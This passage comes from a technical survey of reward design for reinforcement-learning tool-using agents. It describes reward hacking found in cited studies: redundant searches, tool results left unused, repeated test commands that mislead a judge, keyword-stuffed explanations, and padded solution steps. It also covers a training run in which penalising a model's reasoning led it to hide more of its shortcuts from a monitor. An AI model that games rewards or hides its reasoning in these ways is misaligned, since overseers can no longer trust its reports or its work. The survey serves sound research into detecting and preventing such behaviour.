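Evidence for this remedy is mixed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. Pu and colleagues found that the success rate fell by 7 points without a penalty, but they used an outcome reward, so their result concerns unstable training more than a flawed judge.

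Developers can also update the judge as the policy changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy for conversation and added penalties during training for tricks the policy discovered, such as stacking several questions in one reply. Similar tricks appeared whether the reward model scored single replies or averaged scores over a whole conversation, and the paper reports that the penalties helped in both settings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a related method, ARCO, in which the scoring criteria for each step change with the policy.

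One way to update AutoTraj's reward model could be to repair a sample of the current policy's trajectories and train the model on the new pairs. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

### When searching pays better than answering

Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of over-optimisation in a tool-using agent in *Making Every Tool Call Count*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, to answer questions about images, and let it crop an image, search by image or search for text.

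Before reinforcement learning, a stronger model listed the evidence needed for each question. Each of the $N$ steps on a list has a goal, a suitable tool and the information that the policy should find. The stronger model extracted 62% of the lists from successful attempts and reconstructed the rest from failed ones. During training, a judge decided whether each call pursued a goal on the list, and whether the policy's next piece of reasoning stated the required information. The process reward is

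$$P = \frac{0.7\,I + 0.3\,G - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D}{N}$$

where $I$ is the number of pieces of information found, $G$ the number of goals pursued, $M$ the number of calls that match no goal, and $D$ the number of repeated calls for the same goal. The total reward is the answer reward plus a format reward plus $0.5P$. There is no gate, so a wrong answer can still earn the process reward.

For the Meitner question, the list would have two steps, Vienna and the Danube. A policy that finds each with one search gets $P = 1$. If it needs three searches to find Vienna, $P$ falls to 0.9. The penalty for repeated calls is small enough that sensible retries are still worthwhile. A retry subtracts 0.1 and adds 0.7 if it finds the missing information, so it helps on average if its chance of success is above one in seven.

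Long and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for pursuing the right goals, without the reward for finding information or the penalty for repeated calls. After about 100 steps, its answer reward collapsed while its process reward climbed to about 1.6. Late in training, it made nearly four image searches per attempt, compared with about 0.5 for the versions also rewarded for finding information.

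| Process reward | Accuracy on search questions | Accuracy on visual questions | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 59.4% | 83.4% | 1.55 |
| Goals only | 34.6% | 83.4% | 5.36 |
| None | 58.0% | 85.1% | 3.11 |

In one example, the goals-only policy had to find when the game *Stray* would come out on the Nintendo Switch. Its first search returned the date, but it ran eight more searches for the same thing before giving the right answer. The policy trained with the full reward stopped after one search.

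The reward probably caused the collapse, but each version was trained only once, and the table shows the goals-only policy at its final, collapsed checkpoint. The formula above also cannot give a process reward above 1, so the goals-only run must have used a different scale or rewarded repeated calls. It may therefore have differed from the full version in more than the two missing terms.

Overall accuracy was 69.7% with the full reward and 69.6% without any process reward. The full reward did halve the number of calls, although the version without a process reward trained on about half as many questions. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also found that outcome rewards alone can inflate tool use, with a 7-billion-parameter model going from 2.2 to 6.8 turns with tool calls during training. A rising number of calls therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is exploiting a trajectory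 reward. A process reward that rises while answers get worse is a much stronger sign.

Long and colleagues had a judge label every call in 300 attempts per model to see which calls were useful. People checked 100 of the judge's decisions about answers and calls and agreed with 97% of them.

| Model | Repeated | Wrong goal | Wrong tool | Result unused | Needed and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.9% | 4.2% | 24.6% | 2.5% | 63.8% |
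| No penalty for repeats | 13.5% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| Full reward | 1.0% | 1.9% | 14.5% | 3.8% | 78.8% |

The reward for finding information kept answers from collapsing, since training also stayed stable without the penalty for repeated calls. Adding that penalty removed most of the repeats. None of the runs had a KL penalty, so training with a well-designed process reward can remain stable without one.

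Gating the process reward might also have helped, as it did with OpenReward's over-searching judge, but Long and colleagues did not test it. A gate would not have prevented the eight extra searches about *Stray*, because the answer was right.

### Calls whose results go unused

A policy may also call a tool and then reason without using the result, which *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls "tool-call hacking". For example, it might search for the Danube, receive an irrelevant page and answer correctly from memory. It still earns its reward because the call is well formed and the answer is correct. The paper attributes this to format and outcome rewards, which do not check whether the policy used the evidence. A trajectory reward model could make the problem worse if it favours attempts that look thorough, as many judges on Plan-RewardBench did.

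Part of the evidence cited for agents ignoring tool results is that DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent, relied on fewer and fewer of its tools during training. This evidence is weak, because a policy may settle on one tool for good reasons. A better test is to change the returned text in a way that matters to the question and see whether the reasoning or answer changes.

Ma and colleagues built this test into their reward. After each tool result, the policy must write whether the result was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. It earns 1 if the citations exist and agree with that verdict, and −1 otherwise. A policy could satisfy this rule by citing any passage, so a second reward is based on how far the probability of a "helpful" verdict drops when the training software degrades the cited evidence. The policy earns 0.6 if the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, and nothing if it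 stays at 0.9.

This shows whether the verdict depends on the evidence, but the policy could still judge a passage correctly and then answer from memory. A third reward therefore compares the final answer with the cited evidence. Training gradually shifts from these process rewards to the outcome reward, which limits how long the policy can get reward for citations alone. Ma and colleagues report that the method reduces tool-call hacking and performs well on several datasets.

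Rewarding a model for using evidence does not guarantee that it will use more. Long and colleagues' full reward gives credit for stating the information that a call returned, but in their labels the share of calls with unused results was 3.8% after training, compared with 2.5% before. These percentages amount to only about 18 and 16 calls, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. The true shares may be higher, because the judge labelled a call as unused only if it had not already labelled it as repeated, off-goal or made with the wrong tool.

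### Rituals that satisfy a judge

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, software-repair agents improved steadily with process rewards but also learned to exploit them. The agent first writes a plan, and a language model divides its attempt into stages, such as reproducing a bug and testing a fix. Each stage earns 1 if it meets its requirements and −1 otherwise. Code checks some requirements, and a language model judges the others. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

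The remedy is a set of six rules that can lower a step's reward but never raise it. They penalise:

- the third run in a row of the same command
- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- turns without an action before the final one
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed

A step that breaks a rule gets a reward of −1, or keeps its existing reward if that is lower. The policy can increase its reward by avoiding these steps, but not by doing more of anything.

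The method also caps the stage reward. If $\alpha$ is 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, and $b$ is the stage's result, a step that breaks no rule earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,b & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \\ -1 + 0.2\,b & \text{if } \alpha = -1 \end{cases}$$

Steps in successful attempts therefore earn 0.5 or 1.5, and steps in failed attempts earn −0.8 or −1.2, so a failed attempt can't score higher than a successful one, however highly the judge rates it. The stage and rule rewards apply only when no attempt in the group succeeds or at least 75% do. In other groups, training uses only the outcome reward, because it already gives a useful signal.

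After 30 training steps, the agent trained with the six rules repaired 56.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.4% for the agent trained without them. The agent trained without the rules also made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with them, and it ran the repeated commands that the rules target 66.8% more often than the untrained model did. It still repaired more problems than the untrained model, which repaired 44.0%, so the judged stages were useful even while the agent was exploiting them. *Lean4AgenticRL* does not test the cap or the restriction to certain groups separately.

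The rules catch only the rituals that someone anticipated. An agent might evade the rules by changing each command slightly, which the count of repeated commands would miss. In a check of 5,912 stage rewards, 4.8% were wrong, often because the judge was given only part of a long attempt. Agents could learn to exploit these errors too.

Longer tasks may give agents more reason to look for such exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave tool-using agents tasks with up to seven linked steps. Exploits rose moderately up to four steps and sharply at five, where the agents first had to meet criteria they could not check for themselves. The rise was steeper for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no exploits in any of the four task families.

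*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties for using tools early in training can discourage exploration and produce a policy that avoids tools altogether. The rules in *Lean4AgenticRL* are less likely to cause this because they penalise actions that are almost always useless, rather than tool calls in general.

### Writing what the scorer likes

Written reasoning is the easiest part of a trajectory for a policy to change to get a higher trajectory reward, because the policy controls it completely but can only influence what a search engine returns. AutoTraj's training pairs contain style cues, such as missing hedge words, that a policy could imitate without reasoning any better.

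*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the prompt to open every explanation with standard text full of them. This raised the score but added no meaning. The model itself was not trained, but reinforcement learning could find the same trick by trial and error. The judge was also less accurate than it had seemed. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

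Policies can adjust the structure of their reasoning as well as the words. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained policies on mathematics with rewards from a model that checks every step of a solution. Some policies appended an unrelated problem that they had solved correctly, or changed the number of steps. One version of the reward was

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

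where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is the model's verdict on the whole solution. A solution with three correct steps out of four has $k/n = 0.75$. Adding twelve trivial correct steps raises this to 0.94 without fixing the mistake.

Rahman and colleagues address this with a format gate, which gives a solution no reward unless it has exactly one answer and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. Their best policy was rewarded only for the overall verdict, so adding steps did not directly increase its reward. It averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with the true answers. A learned score can therefore work well without an outcome reward, at least in mathematics without tools, if simple rules block the obvious ways to exploit it.

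Rewarding or penalizing a model's reasoning can also make it less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

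If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning grew from about 11 to 46. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but a monitor that relied on its reasoning would have missed far more of them than before. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the change.

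Google's penalty shows that a reward which depends on the text of the reasoning can change the text without changing the behaviour, and this also applies to trajectory reward models. Google's figures do not predict what AutoTraj or Reagent would do, however, because the penalty targeted shortcuts, while a trajectory reward model judges many qualities at once, including tool calls and results. Its effect on reasoning depends on what it has learned to prefer. Reagent's judge, for example, should mark down an agent that acts on an unchecked guess. The agent could respond by checking its guesses, or by no longer writing that they are guesses. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues measured whether their policies became less open in this way.

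The most direct remedy is to score actions and results but hide the reasoning from the reward model. Google's comparison run is evidence that this removes the pressure to conceal shortcuts, but it does not show that the policy takes fewer of them. Some faults are still visible from the calls alone. For example, when Reagent's agent chose the wrong nuclear test, its calls showed that it had never opened the Britannica page. Misreading a page that it did open would be harder to detect. The checks that Long and colleagues and Ma and colleagues use for unused evidence also rely on what the policy writes after a tool result. Developers who hide all of that text would need another test for the use of evidence, such as changing the results and comparing the final answers.

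## What other signals could do the same job?

A trajectory reward model is one way to distinguish between attempts that reach the same final result. Developers can also score each tool call, compare attempts that share a beginning, check whether the calls ran properly, or compare the calls with a reference solution. Some of these signals still help when every attempt fails, unlike AutoTraj's gated reward. The signals also differ in the data they need and in how they treat valid but unexpected solutions.

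### Scoring each tool call

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a small model to score individual tool calls. To get training data, they had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions with a search engine and then label each search it made. A search gets a 1 if it was necessary and its query was good, and a 0 otherwise. For a question about the nationality of Bill Dvorak's fifth cousin, a search for Dvorak's own nationality gets a 0. People checked 100 labelled trajectories and found that 89% of the necessity labels and 89% of the quality labels were correct.

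The reward model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 of these trajectories to predict the probability that a call deserves a 1. During PPO, the policy receives 0.05 times this probability at the end of each call, and 1 for a correct final answer. A rollout that finds Vienna and the Danube with two good searches but answers "Rhine" therefore receives up to 0.05 for each search and 0 for the answer.

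Under GRPO, the method compares each call with the calls at the same position in the other rollouts. Leaving out a discount on later calls, the advantage for the tokens in call $i$ of rollout $g$ is

$$A_{g,i} = O_g + 0.01\sum_{j \ge i} Z_{g,j}$$

Here $O_g$ is the usual outcome advantage, and $Z_{g,j}$ is the score of call $j$ after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation for that position. The weight of 0.01 applies after the division, so it does not cancel as AutoTraj's weight does. When every rollout fails, $O_g$ is 0 and the call scores still provide a signal, but usually of only a few hundredths, compared with ±1 for an outcome reward in an evenly split group.

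Adding the call scores improved average accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.2 points. The comparisons covered search and mathematics, two model sizes for each, and both PPO and GRPO. Switching from PPO to GRPO made a much larger difference on search questions, raising the 3-billion-parameter model from 32.8% to 42.3% with the outcome reward alone. Running the reward model added 8.8% to the time for each training step, not counting data labelling.

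The policy can exploit call scores by making too many calls or too few. Under PPO, an extra call never lowers the reward, because the lowest score is 0. When Ma, Yang and colleagues dropped the necessity label and scored only quality, the policy made almost four searches per question, compared with 2.75 when they used both labels. Accuracy fell to 31.1%, below the 32.8% for the outcome reward alone. Under GRPO, normalising all the calls in a group together taught the policy to stop sooner, because later calls tend to score lower as earlier errors carry over. Comparing only calls at the same position reduced this problem.

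### Whole trajectories or single calls?

The same paper directly compares trajectory-level and step-level scoring. Ma, Yang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter search model with PPO and changed only the extra reward. In one version, a reward model scored the whole trajectory. In another, they merged the scores for individual calls into one trajectory score. The averages below, for two kinds of question, come from their published results on seven benchmarks.

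| Reward | Three sets of mostly single-fact questions | Four sets of multi-fact questions | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.4% | 25.5% | 32.8% |
| With whole-trajectory score | 45.5% | 18.2% | 29.9% |
| With merged call scores | 42.1% | 27.2% | 33.6% |
| With separate call scores | 46.0% | 26.6% | 34.9% |

Adding the whole-trajectory score gave worse results than adding no extra reward, and the drop came entirely from questions that need several facts. Ma, Yang and colleagues suggest that scoring an entire trajectory adds noise. That would fit Plan-RewardBench's finding that whole trajectories are hard to judge.

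They also conclude that separate scores for each call are essential, but the results only partly support this. On multi-fact questions, where crediting the right search should matter most, the merged score did slightly better than separate scores. Label quality may therefore matter as much as where the reward is applied.

The test may also have favoured the separate scores. Ma, Yang and colleagues tried four weights for these scores on these seven benchmarks and kept the best. Accuracy was 32.2% with a weight of 0.01, 34.9% with 0.05, 34.1% with 0.1 and 30.6% with 0.3. They don't report tuning the weight of the whole-trajectory score in the same way. The test also differs from AutoTraj, which uses GRPO and a gate, so it doesn't show that AutoTraj would improve by scoring each call instead of the whole trajectory.

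### Balancing step scores and outcomes

A fixed weight is not the only way to combine step scores with an outcome reward. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Atom-Searcher*, have the policy divide its reasoning into labelled parts, such as a plan or a reflection. A large reasoning model scores each part, and the training software combines the scores into one number $s$ for the whole trajectory. If the format is valid, the reward is

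$$R = \alpha s + (1-\alpha) f, \qquad \alpha = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

where $f$ is the F1 of the answer, $T$ is the current training step and $T_{\max}$ is the last one. An invalid format earns −1. The reasoning score has half the weight at the start, when right answers are rare, and its weight falls to zero by the end.

Because Atom-Searcher uses GRPO, this schedule has less effect than it seems to. As in AutoTraj, the weight cancels when every answer in a group has the same F1, so the reasoning score fades gradually only when the answers' F1 scores differ.

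Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks*, use a method called Principle Process Reward (PPR). A trained model scores each search step between 0 and 1 on criteria such as correctness and relevance. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = s_t + c - 1$$

where $c$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A step with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9 in a successful attempt and −0.1 in a failed one. A step with a score of 0.2 earns 0.2 or −0.8. The policy can therefore learn which steps were better even when every attempt fails, but no step in a failed attempt earns a positive reward.

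However, the formula could affect the number of searches, because each extra step can only lower the total in a failed attempt and only raise it in a successful one. A policy would therefore get a higher total by stopping early when it is likely to fail and searching longer when it is likely to succeed.

PPR's scorer is also only slightly better than Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. On Xu, Li and colleagues' own benchmark of about 2,000 examples, it judged 61.3% of steps correctly, compared with 59.0% for Qwen3-8B. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) adds that neither PPR nor similar methods had been tested on tasks that require dozens of searches, where credit for individual steps should matter most.

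Another way to score a search is to measure how much it improves the answer. In *OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model answers the original question after each search, using only what the policy has found so far. The reward for that search is the change in the answer's F1 score. When a fixed model wrote these answers, the trained policies did worse on HotpotQA and MuSiQue than a policy with no step rewards, even when that model was GPT-4o. Training the policy itself to write them gave gains of about 2 points on each benchmark tested. AutoTraj's reward model also stays fixed during reinforcement learning, although it grades trajectories instead of answering questions.

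### Comparing attempts that share a beginning

Comparing calls at the same position in different rollouts isn't always fair, because the model may have found different information before each one. *PORTool* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison fairer by growing a tree of rollouts, in which several attempts share the same first steps and then branch. Each set of alternative calls therefore starts from the same situation.

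A language model judges each finished attempt and gives an outcome reward $o$ of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, or 0 if the tools could not provide what was needed. Each later attempt $k$ that passes through step $t$ then contributes

$$0.95^{\,T_k - t}\, o_k + v_t$$

to that step's reward, where $T_k$ is the number of steps in the attempt. The small bonus or penalty $v_t$, between −0.25 and 0.25, depends on whether the calls are valid and run successfully. The step's reward is the highest of these values, or their average if the alternatives at the branch would otherwise tie.

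Suppose four attempts share the search that finds Vienna. Two then search for "river through Vienna", and one of them answers correctly. The other two search for "history of Vienna" and fail. If every call is valid and each attempt answers in the next step, the river search gets 0.95 + 0.25 = 1.20 and the history search gets −0.95 + 0.25 = −0.70. Normalising these two scores against each other gives +1 for the river search and −1 for the history search. The training software scales each value and adds it to the average outcome advantage of the attempts that pass through that step. For the search that found Vienna, that average is 0, so the three failures don't make it less likely.

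Wu, Zhu and colleagues also prove that ordinary GRPO can make even a necessary step less likely. But the condition they give for this can hold only if failed attempts containing the step tend to be shorter than successful ones. The cause is therefore partly that GRPO averages over each attempt's length, and not only that it gives every step in an attempt the same credit.

Training used 3,072 real requests to a virtual assistant, with 21 tools for tasks such as checking weather, flights and sports. On 535 other requests, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 52.0% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for GRPO with a similar reward for valid calls. It also used slightly fewer steps. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 42.8% for GRPO. In a separate test, comparisons at branches worked better on their own than outcome advantages for whole attempts, and combining the two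 worked best. These results support step-level credit when training is otherwise equal, but the training scores came from outcomes and call checks, not from a trained trajectory reward model.

This approach needs no step labels and accepts any route that leads to a right answer, but it requires an outcome judge and software that can continue several runs from a shared point. Branching this way is easy with searches, but a tool that changes bookings would need a separate copy of the database for each branch. One lucky guess can also raise the score of every step before it.

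When every attempt gives a wrong answer, the branches still differ in length and in whether their calls were valid. The discount favours short successes, but it also reduces the penalty for a later wrong answer, from −0.95 one step later to −0.81 four steps later. The signal therefore gives little information about which failed attempt came closer to the answer.

### Checks that the software runs

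*TIER* needs neither a learned judge nor a reference sequence of calls. Its reward adds up the results of four automatic checks:

| Check | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| The output has a valid format | 1 |
| Tool names, parameters and data types match the tools' definitions | 3 |
| Every call runs successfully | 1 |
| The final answer is correct | 5 |

The software divides the total by 10. Suppose a user wants to know the weather at the destination of their next flight. An attempt that invents a tool scores 0.1 for its format. An attempt that makes valid calls but checks the weather in the departure city scores 0.5. A correct attempt scores 1. GRPO can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt fails, and any valid route to the right answer gets full marks.

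*TIER* compared rewards on questions that need one to six calls, using Qwen3-8B. The training and test questions used different tools.

| Calls needed | Format and answer | Matching a reference | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 90.0% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 14.7% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 17.3% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 24.4% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

The longest chains provide limited evidence because the published averages imply that only ten test questions need five calls and ten need six, so 90% there means nine out of ten. The gap at two and three calls is much more reliable, since the same averages imply 95 questions with two calls and 75 with three.

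At the start of training, the outcome reward also probably gave no signal for most training groups on questions that need two or more calls, because the untrained model solved none of these questions without examples in its prompt. With three examples, it solved between 50% and 72%, so a short cold start might have given the model enough successes to learn from with the outcome reward. On the Berkeley leaderboard, where the tools were different again, the lead over the format and answer reward was much smaller, at 68.9% to 66.3%.

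These checks do not measure whether a valid call is relevant. When *TIER* removed the check against the tools' definitions but kept the one for successful execution, the policy sent most questions to a few "safe" tools that always ran. Giving the answer too little weight similarly led to valid calls but wrong answers. Rewarding execution does not always help. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that penalties for failed code reduced performance in ToRL.

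The checks are easy to run once the tools exist, but they depend on the policy being able to try calls safely and repeatedly. The 163 tools in this test always gave the same result for the same input. Real services can be slow, charge for each call or make irreversible changes.

### Matching a reference solution

A reference solution gives more detailed feedback, but it can penalise a policy for finding another route. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) limits this problem by matching individual calls only for requests where the correct sequence is known and has no alternatives. In EnvFactory, Xu, Wang and colleagues instead combine a match with the reference calls and a check of the final database:

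$$R = 0.5\,M + 0.5\,D - \gamma P$$

$M$ measures how well the tool calls match the reference, $D$ measures whether the database ends in the right state, and $P$ is a penalty for too many calls, with weight $\gamma$. Neither $M$ nor $D$ is enough alone. Two valid attempts may look up the same records in a different order, which can lower $M$. A lookup also leaves the database unchanged, so you can't tell from $D$ whether the agent made it.

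If $M$ is the share of reference calls that the policy makes, an attempt that makes four out of five but changes the wrong record earns 0.4 before the length penalty. An unexpected solution that matches only one call but leaves the right records earns 0.6. The reward gives partial credit to unexpected solutions and still provides a signal when every attempt fails. A policy could exploit it by copying the usual lookups without completing the task.

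Xu, Wang and colleagues tested five weights for matching on the Berkeley leaderboard. Equal weights gave the best accuracy, 41.4%, and using either check alone gave worse results. They did not compare this reward with a learned trajectory score.

Language models generate EnvFactory's reference solutions, so the method needs no human labels. Agents attempt each request several times, and the software picks the best attempt, removes redundant calls and marks arguments that don't affect correctness. This takes about 214,000 tokens per training conversation, or roughly 200 million for the 953 conversations used in reinforcement learning. Building each environment takes a further 223,000 tokens. Mistakes in the chosen solution can become part of the reward.

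### How the signals compare

Learned scores have their strongest case on tasks such as open-ended research, where a program cannot tell whether a search was sensible.

| Signal | What it needs | Signal when every attempt fails | Accepts unforeseen solutions | Main cost | Main way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory score | Graded or paired trajectories | Not with AutoTraj's gate, but yes in Reagent | If the model recognises them | Scoring every rollout | Writing in a style the model prefers |
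| Tool-call Reward Model | A label for each call | Yes, but weak under GRPO | If the model recognises them | Labelling, plus 8.8% more training time | Making too many or too few calls |
| Branches in PORTool | An outcome judge and resumable tools | Yes, from validity and length | Yes | Judging outcomes and copying tool states | Lucky guesses |
| Checks in *TIER* | Runnable tools, their definitions and answers | Yes | Yes | Building the tools | Valid but irrelevant calls |
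| References in EnvFactory | Reference calls and final states | Yes | Partly | About 214,000 tokens per conversation | Copying usual calls without finishing |
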